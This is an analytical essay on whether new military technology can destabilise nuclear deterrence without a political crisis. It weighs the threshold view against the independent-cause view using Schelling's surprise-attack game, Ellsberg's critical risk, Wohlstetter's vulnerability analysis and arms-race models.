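# Whether new military technology alone can destabilise deterrence without a political crisis

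## What deterrence, stability and a political crisis mean

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the potential attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. The idea is older than nuclear weapons, but the US and Soviet nuclear arsenals made it a subject of formal study. Since the 1950s, strategists have disagreed about how new weapons affect it. Some hold that weapons change only how easily a political crisis becomes a war (the threshold view), while others hold that weapons can cause a crisis or war that politics would not have caused (the independent-cause view).

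If the threshold view is right, a calm decade is a safe one, and governments can protect themselves by staying out of crises and handling the unavoidable ones with care. If weapons can cause war by themselves, political calm is no protection, and governments have to exercise restraint over weapons all the time. The nuclear policy analyst James Acton argues in *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2018) that persuading states to change their military doctrine or choose less dangerous technology is difficult, but much easier than reshaping international politics as a whole.

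Cyber weapons, artificial intelligence, satellite surveillance and long-range precision missiles have revived the argument. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the introduction to a roundtable of scholars, likens this debate to earlier ones over airpower and the atomic bomb. The contributors are pessimistic about the short to medium term, but the introduction also reports that the use of such weapons in combat, notably in Ukraine, has not yet contributed to nuclear escalation.

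### Deterrence between two states

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each have 100 single-warhead nuclear missiles in underground silos, and each knows where the other's silos are. Planners usually assume that destroying a silo takes two warheads. If A fires all its missiles at B's silos, it destroys 50 of them and has no missiles left, while B still has 50 to fire at A's cities. Strategists call A's attack counterforce, meaning an attack on an opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. B has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack. A knows this, so it has no reason to attack. The same is true of B.

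Now engineers on both sides fit ten warheads to every missile. The two forces are still equal, but A can destroy all 100 of B's silos with 200 warheads from 20 missiles and keep the other 80 missiles in reserve. B could do the same to A. Measured in missiles left over, the first-strike advantage, meaning how much better a state fares by attacking first than by being attacked first, used to be negative. Now whoever fires first has 80 missiles left, carrying 800 warheads, and the other side has none. Real missiles fail and warheads miss, so no actual attack would succeed this completely, but the advantage would still shift toward striking first, without any new dispute between the two governments.

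In 1946, Bernard Brodie argued that atomic bombs mainly threatened cities and that the prospect of retaliation made no victory worth having, as Michael Gerson recounts in Colby and Gerson's essay collection *Strategic Stability* (2013). William Borden, in a book published the same year, expected a war "between-the-bases", in which a surprise attack on the enemy's atomic forces could be decisive. In the example, A and B are in the situation Brodie described when each missile carries one warhead, and in Borden's when each carries ten. Thomas Schelling, the economist who later did most to develop the theory, concluded that equal forces are not enough for stability. Deterrence is stable when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back.

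A new weapon's effect on stability depends partly on where it is deployed. The astrophysicist Christopher Chyba (2020) points out in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* that the same multiple warheads are a much less tempting target on submarines, which an opponent cannot find, although a large number of them at sea may still make that opponent fear an overwhelming first strike. "Technology alone" therefore has to include the peacetime decisions to build a weapon and where to put it. Otherwise the answer would always be no, because a design that has not been built cannot threaten anyone.

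### Competing meanings of stability

Schelling recalled in 2013 that the word "stability" came from elementary physics. An equilibrium is stable if it recovers after a disturbance and unstable if it does not. A and B, with their ten-warhead missiles, are in an unstable equilibrium, but it lasts until something disturbs it. Much of the debate is over whether that disturbance has to be political.

Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first once a confrontation has begun. Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build up forces for fear that an opponent would gain by striking first in a future crisis. Together they make up strategic stability in the narrow sense. Governments and scholars also use the term in other ways, often without explaining it. The 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review used "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times and defined none of them. In his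 chapter of Colby and Gerson, Acton reports two wider uses that the American arms-control negotiator Edward Warner had noticed: the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and a region or world in which states enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations.

If stability has that last sense, harmonious relations, then instability means political trouble, and by definition no weapon can destabilise without it. C. Dale Walton and Colin Gray defend a broad, "holistic" conception of this kind in the same collection. Their best example is 1989. The US-Soviet nuclear balance had hardly changed since 1988, yet by the autumn political upheaval had spread across East-Central Europe and nobody could safely predict the Soviet reaction. This is good evidence that danger can rise while weapons stay the same, but it doesn't show whether new weapons can raise the danger when politics hasn't changed.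 The broad definition makes that question hard even to ask.

Acton, by contrast, defines stability broadly. For him a deterrence relationship is stable if neither side has, or believes it has, a reason to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. A state with that concern can launch within minutes, put its forces on alert within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. Acton regards these as one phenomenon at different speeds, so he treats crisis instability and arms-race instability as the same thing. One of his examples is from August 1978, when the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and dispersed aircraft because two Soviet missile submarines had come dangerously close to the East Coast. Another is Nikita Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba. Early in 1962 Khrushchev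 learned that American officials had examined a first-strike plan during the previous summer's Berlin crisis, and Acton thinks this news contributed to his decision. If so, fear about the survival of weapons helped cause the Cuban missile crisis, although that fear had itself grown out of an earlier crisis.

Acton's narrow definition deliberately leaves out many cases. If a weak state fires a nuclear weapon to stave off defeat by conventional forces, he does not count this as crisis instability, because the state's motive was not fear of a nuclear first strike. He separates the cases because the remedies differ. Better-protected missiles and better early warning reduce fear of a first strike, while balancing conventional forces might reduce a weak state's reliance on nuclear threats. There may even be a trade-off in reducing fear of a first strike, since some strategists want an adversary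 to worry about a disarming strike so that it behaves more cautiously.

Chyba also sets the broad definitions aside, but he includes more kinds of escalation than Acton does. He counts a situation as stable only if it is also robust against mistaken escalation, including escalation caused by false information or a breakdown in command and control. An unauthorised launch in peacetime would therefore be a failure of stability under Chyba's definition but not, strictly, under Acton's. The 2026 roundtable introduction defines strategic stability as the lack of any rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use "during conflict", which also excludes peacetime accidents. People who disagree about whether a technology is destabilising may only be using different definitions of stability.

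### Crisis and rivalry

Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld founded the International Crisis Behavior project in 1975 to study military crises between states since the end of the First World War. In the documentation of their data, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (2007), they count a state as being in a foreign policy crisis when a change abroad or at home leads its highest leaders to perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time in which to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities.

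Read literally, the definition could count a false alarm as a political crisis, because a radar screen that wrongly shows incoming missiles could satisfy all three conditions within a minute. A war that started from the false alarm would then have had a crisis before it, and "no war without a crisis" would be true but uninformative. For the question to be worth asking, a political crisis has to mean an acute confrontation between governments that was already under way when the alarm or attack came.

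A standing rivalry is a lasting conflict of interest that can continue for decades without that kind of confrontation. When the political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed thirty years of arms-control theory in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), the superpowers had gone more than a quarter of a century without a major crisis. Crises also occur between states without a standing rivalry. The International Crisis Behavior Project's collection covers crises both within and outside "protracted conflicts" (*Project Info*).

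Much of the disagreement over weapons depends on whether "alone" excludes political rivalry or only an acute crisis. If it excludes rivalry as well as crisis, hardly anyone thinks that weapons alone cause war. Jervis observes that arms controllers never suggested that crisis instability would lead to war without political conflict, and that they did not worry about an American attack on vulnerable British forces. Even a false alarm seems to need a rivalry to lead to war, since an officer who saw missiles apparently arriving from an ally would presumably suspect the equipment. If "alone" excludes only an acute crisis, and two hostile states are still watching each other during a calm year, the answer is far less obvious, which makes this the version worth debating.

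### Where a weapon could change the odds

The chance of war in a given year splits into a part that runs through crises and a part that does not:

P(war) = P(crisis) × P(war given crisis) + P(no crisis) × P(war given no crisis)

The chance of war in a given year is the chance of a crisis that leads to war plus the chance of war without a crisis. This is true by arithmetic, whatever one believes about weapons. It helps analysts keep track of claims but can't be used alone to predict war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals have a 10% chance of a crisis in any year, that a crisis leads to war 5% of the time, and that a year without a crisis has a 0.1% chance of war. Then P(war) is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0059, or roughly 0.6% a year.

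On the threshold view, a new weapon changes only P(war given crisis). If it doubles that figure to 10%, the yearly chance of war rises to 1.09%. On the independent-cause view, the weapon may also make crises more common, and doubling P(crisis) to 20% has almost the same effect, raising the yearly chance to 1.08%. Or it may make war more likely in calm years. Raising P(war given no crisis) from 0.1% to about 0.66% increases the yearly chance of war as much as adding five percentage points to P(war given crisis), because calm years are nine times as common as crisis years in this example. Even if diplomacy then prevented every crisis, the yearly chance of war would still be about 0.66%.

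Few writers fit either view exactly. Jervis is close to the threshold view when he says that the incentives to strike first in a counterforce war would probably not be a menace in times of calm, but could be when tension is high and leaders think war likely. In the 2018 paper, Acton thinks that technology and doctrine would be unlikely to spark a war by themselves but could be pivotal once a conflict had begun. He also argues that weapons programmes heighten tensions and so make conflict more likely in the first place, sometimes with a state that was not the main target. India, for example, develops long-range missiles primarily to reach China, but they also add to its rivalry with Pakistan. In terms of the identity, Acton lets technology raise both P(crisis) and P(war given crisis), and treats war without a crisis as unlikely.

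The terms also depend on each other, which limits what can be learned from the identity. Jervis argues that leaders would feel freer to provoke confrontations if they believed them to be quite safe. A weapon that makes crises more dangerous may for the same reason make them rarer. In the invented example, a weapon that doubled P(war given crisis) and halved P(crisis) would leave the yearly chance of war unchanged at about 0.6%. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) makes the strong claim that conventional war between two rivals becomes far less likely where either would gain by being the first to use nuclear weapons. Even if that is right, having fewer conventional wars might not justify a higher chance of a nuclear one.

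Analysts have to work out case by case which probability a particular technology would change. Chyba offers a framework for doing this, meant for technologies that no military has yet openly deployed on a significant scale. The first step is to assess how fast the technology is advancing, how easily it will spread, and whether rivals can see the progress. Other countries can see missile defence tests, but advances in cyber weapons or in a government's own AI work may stay hidden until somebody uses them. A rival who cannot see the progress is more likely to assume the worst.

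Chyba next considers the implications for deterrence and defence. He asks how much damage an attack could do, whether the victim could tell who was responsible, and whether the victim might mistake spying for preparations to strike. He also asks what effects a defence against the technology would have. An American missile defence might help to deter North Korea, which has few long-range missiles, but China might see it as a way to stop the few Chinese missiles that had survived an American first strike.

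The last part of the framework is a technology's effect on decisions in a crisis. Chyba asks whether the technology rewards the side that strikes first, whether it cuts the time leaders have to decide, and whether it is prone to "normal accidents", the failures that theorists expect in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and too fast for people to step in. He lists such accidents under crisis decision-making, but complexity and speed can also cause trouble without a crisis.

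If new military technology can destabilise deterrence without a political crisis, it might do so in three ways. Two rivals may each come to fear a surprise attack so much that striking first seems safer. A state that expects a rival's new weapon to shift the balance of power may attack while it still has the advantage. Or a false alarm, technical fault or unauthorised act may start a war that no government had chosen.

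## The argument that fear of surprise attack can cause war by itself

In the late 1950s most Western commentators thought that two states with hydrogen bombs would deter each other almost automatically. American officials, with Pearl Harbor still in mind, had been less sure. NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper that shaped early US strategy in the Cold War, warned that two large atomic arsenals might act as "an incitement to war" (Gerson, in Colby and Gerson). The classic statement of this worry is *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) by Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. It argued that a second-strike capability was much harder to achieve than most commentators supposed.

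The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Soviet Union had 10,000 nuclear missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would reach their targets. He estimated that even if the bombers were spread over ten sites, in shelters that only a direct hit could destroy, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

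Wohlstetter thought the real American force was fragile too. The average US bomber flew about 4% of the time, often without bombs or a full load of fuel, though many people believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air and ready to fight. A squadron that cost half a billion dollars over five years could be lost to a missile costing perhaps $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's cost advantage at about ten to one.

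Surviving the attack was also only one of six hurdles. A retaliatory force had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. If each of the last five hurdles stopped a fifth of the remaining force, only about a third would destroy its targets.

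The chance of war also depended on the other side's forces. Wohlstetter wrote that if each superpower could destroy the other's retaliatory force by striking first, they would be like two gunfighters in a Western, and it would be extraordinarily risky for either to wait. This is the clearest form of the independent-cause view, since neither side needs a new quarrel to have a reason to strike. But when he listed the circumstances in which Soviet leaders might see a surprise attack as "the smaller risk", he named a disastrous defeat in a peripheral war, the loss of satellite countries with revolt spreading, and fear of an American attack. The first two are political crises, so only the fear of attack could come from the weapons themselves.

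Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin started *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) from the premise that "a main determinant of the likelihood of war" is the state of military technology and military expectations, as quoted in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a recent essay on Schelling's ideas. They wrote that both superpowers were to some extent "trapped by our military technology". In *On Escalation and Deterrence* (1961), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool wrote that such writers thought unstable weapons could create a danger of war "regardless of anyone's desires".

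Schelling and Halperin call technology a main determinant, which leaves room for others, and they list expectations alongside it. They open their first chapter by saying that strategic weapons may give an enormous advantage to the side that starts a war, "in the event that war occurs". This advantage matters only to a government that thinks war might occur. The argument therefore needs an explanation of how two governments that both want peace could come to expect war.

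### How fear could feed on itself

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still be its victims. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). The chapter begins with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot. The householder knows this, which gives him a reason to shoot first, and the burglar can work that out as well.

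Two hostile states, A and B, might both prefer peace to any war, even one they would win, but each would do better in a war if it struck first. A cannot be completely certain that B will hold back. B knows this, so it has to worry that A will attack even though A wants no war. A can see that B is worried, which gives A a second reason to expect an attack. Each round of worry seems to add to the danger, until a temptation to strike first that was too small to cause a war has grown large enough to cause one.

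Schelling wanted to know whether this compounding would survive a proper calculation. He first tried giving each layer of suspicion its own probability and combining them all. He rejected this because nothing in the formula produces the later terms, and each would be a fresh guess. So he built a game with these payoffs, in which higher numbers are better:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
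| **A holds back** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −0.5, B gets 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | A gets 0.5, B gets −0.5 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

He then added a probability P that a state attacks even though it should hold back. Its leaders might be irrational, the other side might have misjudged their aims, or someone might launch an attack by mistake. Both sides know the value of P.

If A holds back, it gets 1 with probability 1 − P and −0.5 with probability P, an average of 1 − 1.5P. If A attacks, it gets 0.5 with probability 1 − P and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5 − 0.5P. Holding back is better as long as P is below 0.5. More generally, if h is the value of a successful surprise attack, A holds back as long as P < 1 − h. (A's own chance of attacking by mistake does not affect the comparison.)

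Schelling found that two calculating, well-informed governments would not enter a spiral of fear, though people attach his name to the idea. If P is 0.2 on both sides in this game, A holds back. B can do the same sum, so B knows that A will hold back and has nothing to fear beyond the original 0.2. If P is 0.8 on either side, the other side attacks in self-defence, and both end up attacking because each can foresee it. As Schelling puts it, the likelihood of attack either stays where it started or becomes certainty.

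The all-or-nothing result still gives some support to the independent-cause view. Suppose a new weapon raises h from 0.5 to 0.9, making a successful surprise attack worth nearly as much as peace. The limit on P then falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If P stays at 0.2, the two states go from stable peace to certain war, although neither has become more hostile or more careless.

### Nerves and warning systems

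The spiral returns once fear changes the chance that somebody attacks by mistake. In Schelling's first example, the householder becomes more nervous as he comes to think the burglar is more likely to shoot. His hand shakes more, which makes him more likely to fire by accident. The burglar sees this and becomes more nervous too, so either of them could shoot without deciding to.

Officers watching for an attack can mistake a bomber for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and retaliate against an attack that never happened. With the same equipment, they can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will reasonably act on less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear, so it also acts on less evidence.

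Whether this process settles depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each state's yearly chance of attacking by mistake is 1% plus half of the other's. Both chances rise from 1% to 1.5%, then 1.75%, and settle at 2%. If each state instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 10%. If each adds all of it, they keep rising until war is certain. A technology that makes governments react more strongly, perhaps by shortening the time they have to check an alarm, could therefore multiply the danger even if the original 1% stays the same.

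Each government in this process acts sensibly, given what the other is doing, but both end up less safe than if they had agreed to be slower to attack. Schelling notes that the feedback can also reduce the danger, because a rival with a better warning system is harder to surprise. Attacking it is then less attractive, and a mistaken attack would do the attacker more harm. The model also assumes that a false alarm leads to an attack, with nobody waiting for confirmation before the weapons are used.

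### How much fear it takes

A simpler hypothetical calculation shows how much fear a deliberate first strike would need. Suppose a state loses nothing if peace holds, F if it strikes first, and S if it is struck first. Let p be its estimate of the chance that it will be struck if it waits. Its expected loss from waiting is p × S, so it strikes first if p × S > F, or equivalently if p > F/S.

If a state expects to lose 100 when its rival strikes first (S), 90 when it strikes first itself (F), and nothing when neither attacks, it will strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 90% likely. If a new weapon then lets it destroy most of its rival's forces on the ground, and F drops to 20, it will strike if it thinks an attack is more than 20% likely. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called this threshold the "critical risk" and proposed it in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*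 (1960) as a measure of how easily the expectation of being attacked could push a government into attacking.

The same arithmetic also limits the argument. If p is zero, waiting carries no risk, and a government would not attack at any positive F. In an ordinary week a government's estimate of p is presumably a tiny fraction of 1%, so it would wait whether the threshold was 90% or 20%. The new weapon changes the decision only when something has already raised p above 20%. A defender of the threshold view could accept this calculation and say that a political crisis is what raises p that far.

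One can resist that conclusion by looking further ahead than a week. Schelling gives his two players many turns, with a small chance of an irrational attack at each, and finds that whoever has the first turn attacks at once if the total chance is large enough. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1% chance of being struck in any year, for as long as the rivalry lasts. The cumulative chance passes 20% after 23 years and 90% after 230 years. A rivalry expected to last a generation would therefore justify an attack if the threshold were 20%, but it would have to be expected to last for centuries if the threshold were 90%.

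This seems to be the most direct way a new weapon could cause a deliberate war without a crisis, but it depends on strong assumptions. The government has to place no value on the intervening decades of peace, believe that its rival's forces will stay vulnerable, and expect no settlement. It also has to ignore the option of waiting a year and deciding again. A government that values 20 more years of peace, or expects protected missiles within five, has a much weaker reason to attack now.

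### Where the first suspicion comes from

Schelling calls P "exogenous", meaning that it enters his game from outside, and he leaves open whether it stands for madness, misjudged motives or an accident. A standing rivalry accounts for some of it, since few governments can be sure that a rival's leaders will never want war. But to show that weapons can cause war by themselves, it would help to show that they can also create this suspicion.

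Ellsberg's example is the American plan in the late 1950s to put nuclear missiles in Europe, on fixed, unprotected sites within easy reach of Soviet weapons. A well-planned Soviet surprise attack would have destroyed most of them, so they would have added little to Soviet losses from retaliation. But they would have added greatly to the damage from an American first strike, making it worse for the Soviet Union to be struck first. If S doubled from 100 to 200 while F stayed at 20, the Soviet threshold would fall from 20% to 10%, so less fear would be needed for a Soviet attack. The deployment could also add to that fear, because Soviet leaders could see that the United States now had more to gain by striking first, and might think an American attack more likely.

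Wohlstetter had made a similar point about these missiles. Because they would be good for a surprise attack but poor for retaliation, a Soviet planner might infer that the United States meant to strike first. Wohlstetter thought this inference would be wrong but understandable. This is the best answer to the objection that the first suspicion always comes from politics. The argument still depends on an existing rivalry, but not on a crisis.

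Fear of surprise attack may also come from an ambiguous warning. Ellsberg writes that if a government's critical risk is low, an attack could look like a reasonable response to the kind of indications that any warning system occasionally produces. How much an alarm should frighten a government depends on how likely it thought an attack was beforehand. Suppose a radar network detects 90% of real attacks and gives a false alarm one day in a thousand. If leaders put the chance of an attack at one in 100,000 on a quiet day, an alarm should raise their estimate to about 0.9%. If they put it at one in 200 during a confrontation, the same alarm should raise it to about 82%.

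Leaders who reason this way wait on the quiet day, whether their threshold is 90% or 20%. In the confrontation, they wait if it is 90% and strike if it is 20%, so the new weapon changes the outcome from peace to war only in the crisis. The quiet-day alarm would be enough to make them strike only if F were less than 0.9 when S is 100. Leaders with minutes to decide may not reason like this, however, and an officer who simply trusts the radar would be dangerous on any day.

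F could also fall to zero, in which case a state would strike first even without fearing an attack. This can happen if striking first becomes more attractive or if peace becomes less so. Schelling considers the case in which h is greater than 1, so that a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace. Both sides then attack regardless of what they expect the other to do. Reducing the chance that a surprise attack succeeds can restore peace. If h is 1.5 but surprise works only half the time, attempting it is worth 0.75, and both sides hold back again as long as P is below 0.25.

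To bring F to zero between nuclear powers, a weapon would have to destroy almost everything that could retaliate, and the attacker would have to be nearly certain of this in advance. Ellsberg warned against assuming that F is always positive. He cited Wohlstetter's argument that a badly protected American force might do less damage in reply than the Soviet Union had suffered in the Second World War, when it lost more than 20 million people. Wohlstetter also argued that peace might look very bad under abnormal conditions, and the conditions he listed are mostly political, such as a lost war or a spreading revolt.

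Jervis objects that the standard account of crisis stability leaves out how well a state expects to do if peace lasts. A satisfied state may hold back despite a large first-strike advantage, while one that expects its position to collapse may attack for a small one. In any case, if a state attacked because F was zero or negative, that would be aggression or preventive war and would have little to do with the reciprocal fear of surprise.

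### Private doubts about a rival

In Schelling's basic game, the layers of suspicion collapse because each side knows exactly how likely the other is to attack without good reason. Real governments have to guess. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström examine how this guessing affects restraint. Two states in their game decide at the same moment whether to acquire new weapons, and each knows its own attitude but not the other's. Almost certainly, both would most like neither to arm, though each would rather arm if it expected the other to. There is a small chance that a state is a committed armer, which acquires weapons whatever it expects the other to do.

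Under certain conditions, there is only one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, given the other's), and it leads to an arms race with probability one. Baliga and Sjöström call this a "multiplier effect" in their 2001 working paper, where the initial chance that a side is committed to arming can be arbitrarily small.

A simplified illustration, which is not their own model, shows how a 1% chance of facing a government that always arms can lead every government to arm. It has 100 equally likely types of government, numbered from 0 to 99. Type 0 always arms. Type 1 arms if it sees at least a 1% chance that its rival will, type 2 if it sees at least a 2% chance, and so on. Because type 0 always arms, every government faces at least a 1% chance, so type 1 arms too. That raises the chance to at least 2%, so type 2 arms as well. The same reasoning applies up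 to type 99, which would have tolerated a 98% chance without arming. If type 0 did not exist, no government would have to arm.

The chain stops if no type is ready to attack at the next step. If types 0 to 4 behave as before but the other 95 all tolerate any chance of attack below 10%, it stops at 5%. So a small fear of a committed aggressor can destroy restraint among governments that are mostly peaceful, if enough of them are already close to attacking.

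The strongest reason for doubt is that the game is about buying weapons. A government that arms unnecessarily has wasted money, whereas one that starts a nuclear war unnecessarily may have destroyed itself, so there should be far fewer types of government that are close to attacking. In a later paper, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that one side's aggressiveness encourages the other's when conflict would do little harm to either side and the advantage of moving first is large, and discourages it otherwise. Nuclear war would do enormous harm, which suggests that fear should usually make governments more cautious. But a weapon that could disarm a rival would reduce the harm the attacker suffers and increase the advantage of moving first, and under those conditions each side's fear increases the other's.

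Communication can also keep mutual fear from escalating. Baliga and Sjöström show that if states that would arm regardless of what the other side did are rare enough, letting the two sides exchange non-binding messages that are free to send creates an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never happens. Schelling had similarly observed that if the burglar and the householder could check that they understood each other, they could agree not to shoot, and neither would have a reason to cheat. The danger is greater if rivals do not talk in calm years, and they have less to talk about when they hide the development of a technology from each other.

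### Backing down, and other ways out

All these models give a state two choices, but in a real confrontation it can usually also concede the point in dispute. In "Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age" (1989), the political scientist Robert Powell examined crises in which a state may back down. According to Jervis, Powell concluded that, under most plausible assumptions, the situation is less dangerous than one might think.

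The F/S example shows why a way out could matter so much. Suppose a state would lose 20 by striking first, but only 5 by backing down, which would end the danger. It will then never strike, however likely it thinks an attack is, because it would lose less by conceding. Its rival can see this, so it has less reason to fear a desperate attack and less reason to strike first itself.

The best reply is that a concession may not end the danger. If the state still saw a 20% chance of attack after backing down, its expected loss from conceding would be 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 25, and striking first, with a loss of 20, would again be the better option. In a calm year there may also be nothing to concede. If A fears B's new missiles but B has made no demand, A cannot make itself safer by giving way. Powell's result is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that fear would cause war during a crisis than to doubt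 that it would do so without one, although a calm year gives A far more time to find another response.

In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2021) argues that a state whose nuclear weapons are vulnerable has many options in a crisis besides suffering a disarming attack and launching one. Analysts who worry about new technology often say that such a state must "use them or lose them", which he calls a false dilemma. He adds that the argument assumes a state would deliberately choose nuclear war, its riskiest and most damaging option, which is hard to reconcile with the usual theory that states are reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed opponent. More broadly, he argues that the political aims of the states that acquire a technology matter more than the technology itself.

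Ellsberg's version avoids the false dilemma by letting "Wait" stand for the best alternative to striking. Waiting can then mean hiding missiles, sending submarines to sea, calling the other government or doing nothing, and the question is whether p × S is still greater than F under the best of these options. The appeal to deterrence theory does not settle the matter either. The theory predicts reluctance because an attacker expects devastating retaliation, and the worry is about weapons that would weaken this expectation.

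Kroenig's objection is still persuasive as a claim about likelihood. Leaders have so many alternatives that the best one will usually leave p well below any plausible threshold, and striking first makes war certain when the feared attack might never have come. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn thought much the same in 1960. He ranked this kind of war low on his list because leaders in conscious control of events would be much more likely to draw back than to make war inevitable. As Jervis observes, much depends on whether they are in control.

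That condition weakens the case for relying on the other options, because some of the most obvious ways to protect vulnerable weapons, such as keeping missiles ready to launch on warning or letting local commanders fire them if communications fail, also make it easier to launch them by mistake. A government that rejects "use them or lose them" but takes these precautions has moved from Schelling's first game, in which leaders choose war, to his warning-system model, in which war can start without that choice. This model is the more persuasive case for the independent-cause view, because it doesn't require any leader to decide that nuclear war is the smaller risk.

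### What arms control was meant to do

If vulnerable weapons can cause war, two enemies have a common interest in making them less vulnerable, even if they settle none of their disputes. Schelling and his colleagues thought the main purpose of arms control was to reduce the advantage of striking first, and they cared less about the total number of weapons. Schelling points out that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of surviving. Cutting both sides' forces could make war more likely if the remaining weapons were easier to destroy.

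This reasoning reverses some ordinary judgements. A weapon that can kill people but cannot hit the other side's missiles and bombers gives its owner no reason to strike first, so Schelling calls it "profoundly defensive". The dangerous weapons are counterforce weapons, which can hit those missiles and bombers. A government should also want its enemy's retaliatory forces to be safe. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson, Schelling recalls senators asking Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, why he was pleased that the Soviet Union was protecting its missiles. McNamara answered that Soviet leaders could not think of attacking unless they believed their own forces were vulnerable.

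Schelling had taken the idea further in his chapter on surprise attack. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners whose vault needs two padlocks. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Similarly, a rich state might benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system, because the enemy would then be harder to surprise and less likely to mistake a flock of birds for an attack.

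Governments could do much of this without a treaty. The United States kept some of its bombers in the air, gave up missiles that could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and moved to solid-fuelled missiles in protected silos and on submarines. Schelling counts all of these as efforts to stabilise deterrence, and he traces the treaty limiting missile defences to the same reasoning. In the F/S example, such measures raise F. They may also lower p, since a rival with little to gain from a surprise attack has less reason to attempt one.

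Two governments could agree to demand more evidence before they retaliated, but neither could check how long the other would wait before treating an alarm as genuine. Inspectors can count radars and missiles more easily than they can observe how a government decides to act. Schelling therefore thought the two sides might have to improve their warning equipment or visibly give up some of their capacity for surprise attack. But better equipment could increase the danger if it led governments to choose more sensitive settings.

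The United States did not want all the danger to disappear, either. It had promised to defend West Berlin, which Soviet-bloc forces surrounded and greatly outnumbered, and the promise would deter nobody if nuclear war seemed impossible. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Schelling advised President Kennedy to plan any use of nuclear weapons as a way of raising the risk to the Soviet Union until it gave in. He and Halperin had published their book only a few months earlier. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* finds little that was stabilising in this advice, since Soviet leaders might have mistaken a demonstration strike for the start of a general attack.

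## The argument that weapons only change how easily a crisis becomes a war

The Berlin crisis was a dispute over the city's future. Nuclear weapons made it far more dangerous, but the United States and the Soviet Union would have quarrelled over Berlin without them. Defenders of the threshold view think any war between nuclear powers would arise from a political dispute like this one. The strategist Colin Gray stated this position in the title of his 1993 book, *Weapons Don't Make War*.

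The argument has three premises: states fight over political aims, such as territory or influence; they acquire weapons to pursue those aims; and no state gains by attacking another without a dispute. If all three are true, a new weapon can make a war easier to start or harder to stop, but a political dispute has to come first.

A simple calculation shows why the third premise is appealing. Suppose a state places a value v on what it could take from a rival, thinks it has a probability w of taking it, and expects to lose c in a war. It attacks if w × v > c. If the two states have no dispute, v is zero, so w × v is also zero, however good the weapons are.

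Now suppose they do have a dispute, with v at 100 and c at 40. If the state has a 30% chance of success, its expected gain is 30, which is less than c, so it keeps the peace. If a new weapon raises the chance to 60%, the expected gain is 60 and it attacks. A defender of the threshold view can say that the dispute caused this war, because the weapon would have done nothing without it. An opponent can say that the weapon caused it, because the two states had lived with the dispute in peace. Both are right. The expected gain is v multiplied by the chance of success, so neither the dispute nor the weapon can be singled out as the real cause.

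The calculation shows that a weapon can cause a war only if there is a dispute, but not that there must be a crisis. The dispute could be a rivalry that has been quiet for years. To show that calm years are safe, the argument would need its third premise to be that no state gains by attacking unless an acute confrontation is already under way, and the example contradicts this. The premise also leaves out attacks that states make out of fear, as in Schelling's game.

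The premises of the threshold view are therefore not enough to support it, so its defenders also need evidence that new weapons seldom turn a quiet rivalry into a war.

### Weapons as a symptom of rivalry

*The Geopolitics of Strategic Stability*, Walton and Gray's (2013) chapter in Colby and Gerson, traces the Cold War to ideology, history and geography. They write that nuclear weapons did not cause it any more than tanks and aircraft carriers caused the Second World War. Each superpower mistrusted the other and built the forces it thought sensible for deterring a world war or, if necessary, fighting one.

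Supporters of this argument cite the history of arms control. From 1969 the American and Soviet governments spent two decades bargaining over the details of their arsenals. Drastic cuts became possible only once the Soviet empire had collapsed and leaders on both sides thought a nuclear war very unlikely. Peace made disarmament possible, although arms control theorists had expected disarmament to make peace possible. Arms control also flourished in the 1920s, but the Great Depression still created the conditions for nationalist militarism and eventually war.

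This is good evidence that treaties do little to reduce political hostility, but weaker evidence that the weapons themselves were harmless. A treaty that keeps two arsenals roughly equal may leave unchanged the advantage of striking first, which was what worried Wohlstetter and Schelling.

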